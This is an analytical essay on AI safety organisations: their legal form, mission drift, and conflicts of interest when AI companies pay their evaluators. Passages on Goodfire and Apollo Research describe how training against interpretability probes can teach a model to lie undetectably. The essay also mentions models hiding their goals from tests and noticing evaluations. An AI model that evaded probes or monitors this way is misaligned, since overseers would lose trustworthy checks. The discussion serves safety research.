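An example with invented numbers shows how speed and direction trade off. A nonprofit has 12 researchers, all working on extreme risks. A company has 50 staff, of whom 40 build its product and 10 do the same research as the nonprofit. One unit is a year of one researcher's work on extreme risks. If none of the product work transfers to extreme risks, the company produces 10 units a year and the nonprofit produces 12. If 5% transfers, they are level, because 5% of 40 is 2. If 25% transfers, the company produces 20.

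On these figures, only a small share of a large company's product work must transfer for the company to match the nonprofit. But if customers' demands move six of the ten researchers onto the product, that share rises to about 17%. If the product also makes dangerous AI more profitable to build, it can do more harm than good, and a larger company then does more damage. Woods guesses that the typical AI safety company slightly raises the risk of catastrophe and that the typical nonprofit has no effect, but she gives no evidence for either guess.

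Dave Orr, who has sat on charity boards and worked in private companies, replied that nonprofits easily end up doing things that don't affect the real world. Funding decisions come once a year and results are hard to measure, so staff seldom learn when they are wasting their time, whereas a business hears from its customers at once. He thought this mattered more for auditing and testing than for policy, because an excellent test that nobody adopts achieves nothing. Woods answered that customers' feedback would make a founder good at building things that sell, but that a popular evaluation might not measure anything relevant to human extinction.

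Selling products and seeking grants suit different kinds of safety work. Someone building a test for frontier AI companies needs to know whether the companies' engineers can use it, and customers will tell them. Research on whether a future model could hide its goals from every available test has no customers to give feedback.

Grants also distort research more than Woods's account suggests. A few funders provide most of the money, and they tend to share an outlook, so if one dislikes a researcher's idea, the others may too. BlueDot points out that a startup that loses one investor can approach many more who don't share that investor's views. Researchers who depend on grants also learn to prefer work that impresses grantmakers or gets into prestigious conferences. This influence is probably weaker than that of revenue, but harder to notice, because the funder and the researcher agree that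 the work is important.

Relying on a few donors is also risky. The Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed, gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in about six months. It ended when FTX collapsed in 2022, and hundreds of millions of dollars that people had expected for AI safety and related causes never arrived. This is evidence against relying on one rich donor more than against grants in general, since venture capital can also become scarce.

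Woods makes an exception for expensive research, because only a handful of donors can afford to fund it and a founder they turn down may have to start a company. Hobbhahn's automated safety work is largely research of this kind, so the two disagree less about large computing projects than about other work.

### What businesses actually spend

Hobbhahn's figure for IT security is roughly right, if a little low. The research firm IANS found that security's share of IT spending rose from 8.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024 and then fell to 10.9%, according to DIGIT (2025). Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* (2026) reports a share of 5.8% from a survey of retail and hospitality companies. That figure is doubtful, because the same survey put security at 0.75% of revenue and IT at 3.9%, which would imply a share of about 19%.

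These shares describe what companies spend on protecting computers. They don't establish whether AI safety will take a similar share of AI spending. Hobbhahn offers an analogy on that question, and Ho guesses that risk and compliance will take a mid to high single-digit percentage.

Interest in securing AI is high. ETR (2026), a technology research company, surveyed 517 security leaders and found that protecting language models and other generative AI had overtaken cloud security as their top budget priority. In PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), a survey of 3,934 business and technology leaders, half of the security leaders said attacks on AI systems were among the threats they were least prepared for. When PwC asked what was influencing their spending priorities, 45% chose securing AI and autonomous agents.

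Much of the spending labelled AI is for purposes other than AI safety. About seven in ten security chiefs in IANS's 2026 survey called AI their top priority for new spending, but the areas Jones (2026) mentions in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* are automating security work and controlling who can log in to what. Automating security work means buying AI to defend computers, which needn't make any AI safer.

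Companies that call security a priority may also have little new money to spend on it. IANS found that security budgets grew by only 5% in 2026, after 4% the year before. PwC found that 84% of security and finance leaders expected their budgets to rise, which fits IANS's result if most of the rises are small. In the retail and hospitality survey, some companies paid for AI projects by taking money from other work. A new safety firm may therefore have to persuade a customer to cancel something else.

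The problems companies report are mostly mundane, as Ho expected. Help Net Security's *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* (2026) describes a survey by DNSFilter, which sells internet filtering and so has an interest in the results. Some 40% of respondents would spend their next security dollar on AI security and governance. Their complaints were about staff, and 46% of respondents' employers had found someone connecting an unapproved AI tool to company accounts. Better access controls, one of Hobbhahn's own examples of transfer, would help with that, but a company can solve the whole problem without learning anything about scheming.

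Many businesses have no written rules for AI. *Businesses boost AI spending as governance lags behind* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 185 people who lead business transformation projects. Only 46% of their organisations had an AI governance policy, and 27% had neither a policy nor a plan to write one. Most of the retail and hospitality companies had at least a partial policy, so the results vary by industry and by who answers.

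The best sign of demand for Hobbhahn's preferred product is that businesses don't trust agents to act alone. Only 22% of PwC's respondents would let AI carry out defensive security actions without human approval. PwC, which sells advice on such matters, recommends that when an outcome must be right every time, an agent's output should first pass through a control the agent can't influence. A good monitor would be one such control. But none of these surveys measures how much businesses spend on testing or monitoring AI for dangerous behaviour, so the large market is still a forecast.

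### When the argument holds

Hobbhahn's own condition is that the product's incentives must align with safety and meaningfully increase it. A founder can test the vaguest part of this, which is whether commercial work transfers to safety problems. Suppose a monitoring firm keeps a copy of its monitor from before it had customers. After a year of improvements that customers paid for, it runs the old and new versions, with the same underlying AI model in each, on scenarios in which an agent deliberately hides a harmful plan. If the new version catches no more of those plans than the old one, the year's commercial work has not transferred to that problem, even if customers like the result.

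Even a product that passes may not need a company. A small team that can do its work on a modest grant gains little from investors and takes on their expectations. Hobbhahn notes that some useful research could earn money on a small scale without growing enough to interest investors, and suggests a nonprofit, a small consultancy or a loss-making division of a larger organisation for such work. A company makes more sense when the work needs real customers' data or far more computing than donors will pay for. The case for one also depends on nobody else being about to sell the same thing. A monitoring startup competing with Datadog, for example, has to offer something Datadog would not build, such as detection of deliberate deception.

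Few founders can know these things when they have to choose a legal form. Hobbhahn proposes that donors or investors pay for six months of exploration first. If the research turns out to be a product, the founders would start a public benefit corporation and the money would become an investment in it. If not, they would start a nonprofit and the money would become a donation.

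## How revenue can pull a safety firm off course

A founder can pick a good product and a suitable legal form and still end up running a company that does little for safety. The drift usually begins when a customer makes a reasonable request.

### From one request to a new business

Suppose a firm sells a frontier AI company a test of whether coding agents cheat. The test has a programming task, a sealed-off computer for the agent to work on, and a program that scores the result. The customer likes it and asks for reinforcement learning (RL) environments too, which are simulated tasks that developers use to train a model by rewarding it for success. An environment has the same three parts as the test, so the firm can start at once. But unlike running the test, training in an environment makes the model more capable.

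The customer needs the test only before a release, but it trains models all year and keeps ordering new environments, which soon earn more than the test. The firm hires engineers to meet the orders, and many of them join because they like building environments. When the firm next raises money, investors value it by its growing environment business. The few people who still study cheating now bring in less than their salaries, and at every budget meeting someone can fairly ask why the firm keeps them. Nobody has decided to abandon the mission, but returning to it would mean breaking contracts, dismissing most of the staff and disappointing investors who put money in because of the environment business.

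In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn warns that safety firms may drift toward more profitable work, because the AI companies that buy safety evaluations also want capability evaluations and RL environments. He expects a similar problem for firms that sell monitors. A record of everything an agent did shows where it failed at its job as well as where it misbehaved, and developers will pay for help with the failures. There are also only a few frontier AI companies, so a firm may turn instead to ordinary businesses whose problems have no clear connection to extreme risk.

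A firm that sells RL environments does more damage than one that ends up selling ordinary business software, because it speeds up the technology its founders were worried about. Selling business software mostly wastes the founders' time.

Hobbhahn worries about motivated reasoning, because nearly every choice of profit over safety comes with an argument that it will help safety in the long run. For example, selling RL environments might fund more safety research, and the firm might learn to build better monitors in general by building one for everyday mistakes. He thinks both arguments can be true, but that it is very hard to tell when they are. His main safeguard is to have founders who care about the mission. This is weak protection against motivated reasoning, since those founders have the most need to believe that a profitable detour serves the mission. A founder could do better by writing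 down, before any offer arrives, which work the firm will refuse.

### Effort moves to what pays

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the underlying problem in 1991, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. They considered an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. In a simple version, the employee spends t₁ hours on a task the employer can measure and t₂ hours on one it can't, and an hour of either is equally tiring. An hour on the measured task earns b₁ and an hour on the other earns b₂. The employee will do some of both only if

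b₁ = b₂ = C′(t₁ + t₂)

where C′ is what one more hour of work costs the employee in effort. If b₁ is higher than b₂, the employee does none of the unmeasured task, because the same hour always earns more on the other one. The employer can't simply raise b₂, since it can't see how much of that work the employee has done. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that it may do best to weaken the reward for the measured task, and in some cases to pay a flat salary. People will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and a flat salary doesn't push them towards one task. They also recommend giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people.

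A safety firm is in roughly the employee's position. Its customers and investors reward sales, which they can count every month, but nobody can count the catastrophes the firm prevented. The analogy is loose because the founders value safety work for its own sake, which acts like a reward b₂ that no customer has to pay. But customers can keep raising b₁, the reward for sales, while the founders' concern for safety probably stays about the same.

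An example with invented numbers shows what this does to a firm with ten engineers. Each costs $200,000 a year, so the firm needs $2 million to cover its payroll, and it has no other costs. Its engineers can do three kinds of work:

- Shared work sells and also lowers extreme risk. It earns $250,000 per engineer and produces 0.6 units of risk reduction, but there are only enough customers for four engineers.
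- Sales-only work earns $350,000 per engineer and does nothing for extreme risk.
- Safety-only work earns nothing and produces one unit per engineer.

If the founders want to reduce risk as much as they can while covering the payroll, they put four engineers on shared work, three on sales-only work and three on safety-only work. Customers then start paying $500,000 per engineer for the sales-only work. The table shows how the result depends on the firm's response.

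| Situation | Shared | Sales-only | Safety-only | Revenue | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price rise, firm covers its payroll | 4 | 3 | 3 | $2.05m | 5.4 |
| After the price rise, firm still only covers its payroll | 4 | 2 | 4 | $2.0m | 6.4 |
| After the price rise, investors expect $3.5m | 4 | 5 | 1 | $3.5m | 3.4 |
| After the price rise, firm earns as much as it can | 0 | 10 | 0 | $5.0m | 0 |

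A better-paid sideline is good for safety as long as the founders only want revenue to cover the firm's costs, because fewer engineers have to work on the sideline to support the rest. It becomes bad for safety once the firm has a growth target. If investors value the firm at ten times its annual revenue, and an engineer doing only paid work brings in $500,000 a year, then moving one engineer from safety work to paid work adds $5 million to the firm's value. A founder who turns that down for the sake of the mission has to do so again every year, and has to explain the decision to investors and to staff who own shares.

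### Evidence from social enterprises

Researchers have studied drift in social enterprises, which combine a social purpose with a commercial business. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) treats drift as a perceived break between an organisation's actions and its image. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate how often drift happens, but it suggests a useful distinction between a change in the work and the impression of one. A firm may move most of its staff onto new work without outsiders noticing, or it may seem to have betrayed its purpose when it is only carrying out a plan that its supporters had overlooked.

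The best data on mission drift come from microfinance, which provides small loans to poor people whom banks turn away. A $100 loan takes nearly as much staff time as a $1,000 loan but earns a tenth of the interest, so a lender that must cover its costs has a reason to seek richer clients. Researchers usually look for this shift by tracking average loan size, because richer people tend to borrow more.

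Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2007), in *Financial Performance and Outreach*, compared 124 microfinance lenders in 49 countries. Among those that lent to individuals, larger lenders tended to serve wealthier clients, as one would expect if lenders drift as they grow. The pattern was weaker among those that lent to groups. Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, studied 379 lenders in 74 countries over 11 years. They found no rise in average loan size across the industry and no general shift towards city customers or individual loans. Lenders with higher average profits tended to make larger loans, but those with lower costs tended to make smaller ones.

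These results conflict less than they seem to. A comparison of large and small lenders can't show whether the large ones moved to richer clients or served them from the start. Mersland and Strøm followed the industry over time, but they used lenders that rating agencies had assessed, which may not be typical. Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions*, add that a larger average loan doesn't prove drift. Reliable borrowers often move on to bigger loans, and a lender may take on some richer clients to pay for its loans to poor ones.

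Hiring may matter as much as revenue. *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) compares two commercial lenders in Bolivia. BancoSol hired some people for their banking skills and others for their social commitment, and the two groups fell into a long conflict. Los Andes mostly hired people with neither background and trained them in its own methods, which worked better. Two cases are too few to settle the question, but the result suggests that founders should worry about whom they hire for a new product as well as what it earns.

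Microfinance lenders do face commercial pressure to drift from their mission, but many seem to withstand it. AI safety firms may find that harder. The poor people a microfinance lender exists to help are among its paying customers, whereas hardly any of the people a safety firm hopes to protect from a catastrophe are. Outsiders can also look at a lender's average loan size for signs of drift, but they have no comparable figure for a safety firm.

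### Goodfire's turn to designing models

In a December 2024 statement, the interpretability company Goodfire (2024) called safety fundamental to its mission and named auditing and red-teaming among the most promising uses of its tools. In April 2025 it raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic. Silicon Valley Daily reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called interpretability research one of the best bets for making AI systems understandable and steerable. Anthropic invested only $1 million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarising a report by The Information. That was 2% of the round and probably gave Anthropic little influence.

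In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), whose headline gives the wrong amount. The company planned to spend part of the money on a "model design environment", a platform on which customers find the parts of a model that cause an unwanted behaviour and change them through training. On the same day its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, explained the idea in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, using the example of a model that learns from arithmetic problems written in pirate slang. Ordinary training teaches the model both the arithmetic and the slang. Goodfire wants to identify the separate lessons inside the model and let the developer keep only the arithmetic.

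Critics worried that this would make interpretability less reliable as a safety check. A researcher can build a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is lying. If a developer then trains the model to score low on the probe, the model may become honest, or it may learn to lie in a way the probe can't detect. A reader who commented on *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* argued that the training pressure moves into the parts of the model that nobody understands, which would leave the developer with a worse model and a probe that no longer works.

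McGrath accepts that simple versions of the method fail in this way. In an experiment on hallucinations (confident false statements), Goodfire attached the probe to a frozen copy of the model, so that training could not alter the internal activity the probe read. He reports that the method reduced hallucinations and that the probe could still detect them in the trained model. He suggests using some interpretability tools for training and different ones for testing, to keep an independent check. But he admits that the idea is hypothetical and that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models store information, so they might all fail together. In a later discussion, he said he would not endorse the technique for training a frontier model without a strong solution to this problem.

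A researcher at Google DeepMind defended this kind of work in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argued that nobody knows how badly such training damages the tools, or whether the tools are reliable enough to serve as a final check even without it, and that research is the way to find out. One reply was that AI companies tend to use a technique that works unless someone has already shown it to be harmful. If so, a firm that sells the technique would spread it before anyone had answered the safety question. This reply is a persuasive argument against selling the method, but not against studying it.

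Goodfire's public emphasis clearly shifted between 2024 and 2026 from examining models to shaping them, but it is much less clear that revenue caused the shift. When the company raised money in April 2025, its chief executive, Eric Ho, already wanted to make neural networks "easy to understand, design, and fix", and the company already offered to help customers train models through its platform. The shift looks more like an existing plan that gained funding than a change of purpose, although that plan may have been partly commercial from the start.

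Outsiders also disagreed about how much the business depended on this work. In the LessWrong thread *themanxloiner's shortform*, one critic said that people who knew the company had told him the technique was crucial to its sales pitch. Another participant thought it was one of several directions and not crucial to profits, and McGrath agreed. Neither account is conclusive, because the critic's sources are anonymous and McGrath has an interest in the answer.

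McGrath also said that frontier AI companies were highly unlikely to become Goodfire's main customers. There are few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and any of them could learn the method and then do without Goodfire. But he would not promise never to sell to them. He wanted to keep the option of selling them monitoring tools, which he thought were almost certainly harmless, and a training method if Goodfire became confident that it was safe. The critic replied that he mostly expected a frontier company to buy Goodfire outright.

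OpenAI explored buying Goodfire in the summer of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while its staff were trying to understand how its models had caused security breaches. A senior OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial arrangement, according to IT之家, which cites the same report. The two sides did not agree on a sale. The account relies on unnamed people who knew about the talks.

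Goodfire reportedly stayed independent for a commercial reason, because its managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it sold its technology to several AI developers. That plan fits poorly with McGrath's expectation in February, at least if those developers include frontier companies. Goodfire has since agreed to work inside OpenAI, where its researchers will look for unexpected behaviour during training. This doesn't break a promise, since McGrath had said the company might sell similar monitoring, but frontier companies now matter more to the business than he expected nine months earlier.

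In the same discussion, a critic said that Goodfire had asked staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and had in some cases kept the agreements secret. McGrath declined to discuss the details but said the agreements were no longer part of the default paperwork. Such agreements make mission drift harder to detect, because former employees are often the first people able to describe it.

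### Apollo Research's change of legal form

Apollo Research began in 2023 with a plan to study deception, in which a model hides that it is misaligned. *Announcing Apollo Research* calls this a crucial part of many catastrophic scenarios. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave the group $1,535,480 to start up.

Apollo Research said it became a public benefit corporation in January 2026 because demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Fifty Years, which also runs the 5050 programme, led the new company's first funding round. Donors had paid for some of Apollo's work, so it hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property and bought it from the nonprofit at that price. Apollo says it had told foundations since 2023 that it might make this change. The nonprofit is to spend its remaining money on its original mission.

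The new company created a product team separate from its researchers, much as Holmström and Milgrom would recommend. Individual researchers then don't have to choose between a paper and a sale, but the research budget is still unprotected because the same managers decide how many people each team gets.

Apollo Research sells Watcher, a monitor for coding agents. According to Apollo's own figures in *Announcing Watcher Live*, Watcher catches 93% of serious failures, wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless actions and adds 3 to 5% to the cost of running an agent. Apollo advertises protection against leaked data, deleted code and systems that stop working, and *Watcher is now self-serve* also promises to keep programmers productive. Customers will pay for these benefits whether or not Watcher also helps to catch scheming.

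So far there is little sign that the product has replaced the original work. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* still presents scheming as the central danger, and the company still studies it and advises governments. In October 2026, Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* said the company was moving from attacking AI companies' monitors from outside to evaluating them mainly from within. That takes it closer to frontier AI companies, whereas Hobbhahn had warned about a drift towards ordinary businesses. However, the staff page lists Hobbhahn himself under monitoring and product. This is a small hint about where his limited time goes, although he also testified about scheming to the US Senate that autumn.

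Apollo has documented a new legal form and an additional business. Calling these changes mission drift is a prediction, which would be confirmed if the research team shrank while the product team grew, or if Apollo dropped a study of scheming because Watcher's customers had no use for it.

### Mechanize and Promptfoo

Mechanize builds RL environments for AI companies, the product Hobbhahn feared safety firms would end up selling. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, all formerly of the research group Epoch AI, founded it in 2025. Its declared goal was to automate all work in the economy, which its founders expected to create enormous wealth. Some people in AI safety felt betrayed. Donors worried about AI risk had supported Epoch, and these critics suspected that its research had been helping AI developers all along.

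But Epoch remained a nonprofit that publishes data and forecasts about AI. Three of its staff left to found Mechanize, which they announced openly and argued was good for the world, so neither Epoch nor the founders drifted gradually into the new work. The case instead shows a different kind of harm: a nonprofit trains people and gives them a reputation, and they can take both to a company whose work its donors oppose. This counts as harm in the earlier calculation of an organisation's counterfactual effect, but only to the extent that those people wouldn't have built the same company without their years at Epoch.

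A tool can get a new owner even if its makers' views stay the same. Promptfoo made widely used open-source software that attacks AI applications to find their weaknesses. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy the company and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents. The companies said they would keep developing the open-source version. Promptfoo worked on application security rather than extreme risk, so the purchase isn't a clear case of drift from a safety mission. But customers used its software to test models from many developers, and one of those developers now owns the company. An obvious concern is that OpenAI will neglect the features that help people compare its models with a competitor's, though the purchase alone isn't evidence that it has.

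Most buyers of such firms have been security companies. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point bought Lakera, all in 2024 or 2025. A large security company can offer a small firm's tool to thousands of customers, which is good for safety if the tool reduces a serious risk. But the buyer will also decide what the engineers build next, and it has no particular reason to have them work on extreme risks. Founders who take venture capital will probably have to decide whether to sell to such a company.

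### Counting firms that stayed on course

Defenders of safety companies reply that a few well-known stories don't establish a pattern, and they are right about the cases here. Goodfire may be following its original plan, Apollo has added a product without visibly giving up its research, Mechanize was a new company, and Promptfoo never focused mainly on extreme risk. People who see a pattern often have OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, but those companies train frontier models and face different pressures from a firm that sells monitoring tools.

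The same scarcity of cases means nobody can rule the pattern out. Suppose someone followed four safety firms for five years and none drifted. If each firm had a 50% chance of drifting, independently of the others, all four would stay on course about 6% of the time, so even a high rate of drift could go undetected. With 30 firms and no drift, a true rate above about 10% would be unlikely.

A fair count of how often safety firms drift would start from a list of every firm that declared a safety purpose before a certain date, including those that closed or that nobody wrote about. Otherwise it will overstate drift, since a firm that takes a billion-dollar valuation and changes direction gets far more attention than one that keeps selling the same test to the same customers. Irregular, for instance, still does the kind of security testing it did in its early years, and critics have discussed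 it for reasons other than drift. The count should also treat closures separately, because a firm that turned down all lucrative work outside its mission and ran out of money has not drifted but no longer reduces risk.

The researchers would then compare each firm's founding plans with how its staff spend their time several years later. People who don't know which firms are famous should judge whether the work still fits the plans. They should judge a group of nonprofits too, because donors can also pull an organisation off course. Most of this information is private. Each year, using the same categories, a firm that wanted to be believed could publish how many staff work on products, on safety research that no customer pays for, and on making models more capable.

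## What happens when the evaluated company pays the evaluator

A company that pays for an evaluation of its AI model also decides whether to hire the same evaluator again. Economists call this arrangement issuer-pays, a term from credit rating, where the issuer of a bond (the company or government borrowing the money) chooses and pays the agency that judges how likely it is to repay. An evaluator can please such a customer without lying, by leaving a borderline result out of the summary or stopping its tests once it has enough material for a respectable report.

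Kalkar and colleagues point to the ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that couldn't get the top rating from one agency would go to another, and investors relied on ratings that hid the real risk. Kalkar and colleagues think evaluators have the same reason to be lenient when AI companies can shop around.

### When leniency pays

An evaluator gains financially from a lenient report when

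F > p × L

F is the future income the evaluator expects after a lenient report minus what it expects after an honest one. The chance that someone catches the leniency is p, and L is what the evaluator loses if caught, such as other customers or a licence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company pays an evaluator $2 million a year and could keep hiring it for five more years, for a total of $10 million. The evaluator finds a serious weakness in a model. It expects a 50% chance of losing the customer if it reports the weakness plainly, and a 10% chance if it plays the weakness down. Playing it down therefore saves an expected $4 million in fees (40% of $10 million). But there is a 5% chance that someone later exposes the report, which would cost the evaluator $30 million in other business, so the expected loss is $1.5 million. On average, the evaluator is $2.5 million better off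 if it plays the weakness down.

| Change to the example | F | p | L | Average gain from leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4m | 5% | $30m | +$2.5m |
| The company may hire the evaluator for only two more years | $1.6m | 5% | $30m | +$0.1m |
| An outside fund chooses and pays the evaluator | $0.5m | 5% | $30m | −$1.0m |
| A second team repeats some of the tests | $4m | 20% | $30m | −$2.0m |
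| An evaluator that is caught also loses its licence | $4m | 5% | $60m | +$1.0m |
| The evaluator also sells the company $50m of other services, and leniency protects a tenth of that | $9m | 5% | $30m | +$7.5m |

In this example, repeating the tests makes honest reporting more profitable than leniency for the evaluator, but doubling the penalty doesn't, because the evaluator hardly ever gets caught. A bonus for accurate reports would work like a penalty, since a lenient evaluator risks losing it.

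L also depends on what the evaluator's other customers want. Customers who want a report that outsiders will believe will leave an evaluator caught flattering a client, but those who want flattery themselves may not mind, and some may even prefer such an evaluator.

The incentive can work even if nobody makes this calculation. Suppose five evaluators all report exactly what they believe, but some are blunter. If customers mostly renew the contracts of the gentler ones, those evaluators will be doing most of the evaluations after a few years.

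### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on this problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India that requires its dirtier plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

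The researchers worked with the regulator for two years on all 473 eligible plants in two regions. They randomly put 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of an honest audit and a small profit.
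- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Random assignment and the fixed fee lowered F, because a plant could no longer replace or underpay an auditor who reported bad news. The repeat visits raised p, and the accuracy bonus raised L.

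Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, where the auditors didn't know this would happen. The table compares the two systems. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
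| Soot and dust readings that the engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit according to auditors, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average understatement by auditors, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

The new system eliminated about 80% of the false reports of compliance. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest people.

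About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

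The four parts were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The bonus and the repeat visits may both have mattered. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when the bonus began, and auditors working under the old system became more accurate after engineers had recently checked one of their plants. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. A generous fee does little good if an auditor can also take a bribe and nobody repeats the readings, and repeat visits do little to deter false reports if plants still prefer to hire lenient auditors.

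The old system had safeguards that people now propose for AI. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could ban an auditor for inaccurate reports. Auditors still invented results, which suggests that rotation and the threat of losing a licence are weak safeguards when companies choose their own auditors and nobody repeats the auditors' work to check it.

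Gujarat's package is much less certain to work for AI. Engineers can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the two numbers. Two competent evaluators can reach different conclusions about an AI model because they phrased their questions differently, or because the model noticed it was being tested in only one of the evaluations. Disagreement is therefore weak evidence that one of them was lenient, which makes p hard to raise. Gujarat also had 34 audit firms to assign in the second year, whereas only a handful of organisations can do some of the hardest AI evaluations.

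The reduction in pollution also depended on having a regulator that used its powers. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. An honest report on an AI model has less effect if nobody has the power to act on it.

### Credit ratings before and after the switch

Credit rating agencies once charged investors, who wanted to know which bonds were safe. Moody's switched to charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. Between those years, the two agencies rated many of the same corporate bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, studies ratings from this period.

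When S&P charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After it began charging borrowers instead, its ratings rose until the two agencies no longer differed. The increase occurred in bonds where S&P could expect higher fees or where the borrower's credit was weaker. This fits the inequality, since F increases with the fee and a weak borrower gains more from a lenient rating.

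Comparing the agencies on the same bonds rules out many other explanations, such as a change in the economy that affected both. But the study covers only one switch by one agency, and higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. S&P may have been too strict before 1974, or it may have learned more about borrowers once they became its customers. Günter Strobl and Han Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, later compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

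Credit ratings resemble AI evaluation more than pollution readings do, because they also depend partly on judgement. If the comparison holds, leniency towards AI companies will be hardest to see when a model is obviously harmless or obviously dangerous, and will show up in borderline decisions that matter a great deal to a large customer.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Accenture would evaluate it from the inside. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its staff will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test the safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* describes this as spending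 on capacity for this kind of work, so the figure doesn't measure Accenture's fee.

Anthropic doesn't defend issuer-pays as a permanent system. It is paying Accenture itself for now because of the "importance and urgency of this work", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that it was awkward for Anthropic to announce this arrangement while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. But Anthropic had no pooled fund to pay into, and waiting for one would have meant going without these evaluators for months or years.

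Anthropic also wants outsiders to see information that it can't publish because criminals or competitors could use it. It chose Accenture partly because the firm knows how businesses use AI. Accenture gains an early position in a new line of business. The agreement isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers.

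Accenture's size gives it some protection from the usual problem with issuer-pays. A small evaluator might have to lay off half its staff if Anthropic dropped it, but a consulting firm with thousands of clients would survive. Accenture also has a valuable reputation to lose, so its L is large.

The stronger objection is that Accenture also makes money when businesses adopt Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group to help large firms use Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use it. Accenture also advertises Cyber.AI, a security product the two companies launched together. A report that made businesses afraid of Claude would cost Accenture sales even if Anthropic promised never to end the evaluation contract. Paying for the evaluation from an outside fund would not remove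 this conflict.

Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before its partnership with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Working with both companies gives Accenture less reason to favour either. But it earns more from both if businesses believe the most capable models are safe to buy, so it still has a reason to avoid alarming findings about the technology as a whole.

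These sales also give Accenture a good reason to look for faults. If Claude damages a client's systems, the client may blame the consultants who installed it. Accenture therefore benefits from finding a weakness and telling Anthropic privately, while a public report could reduce its sales. Its evaluations may be more useful to Anthropic's engineers than to anyone deciding whether to trust Anthropic. The agreement is too new to show whether Accenture softens what it publishes.

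### METR's donors

METR avoids the issuer-pays model by refusing money from AI companies and their executives, and it has reported about $71 million in new commitments from other sources. Evaluators can evidently raise substantial funding without charging the companies they examine.

METR has also gained extensive access to Anthropic on these terms. In September 2026, the two were discussing embedded evaluation, with METR using its own funds. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can still withdraw that access, but doing so wouldn't reduce METR's income.

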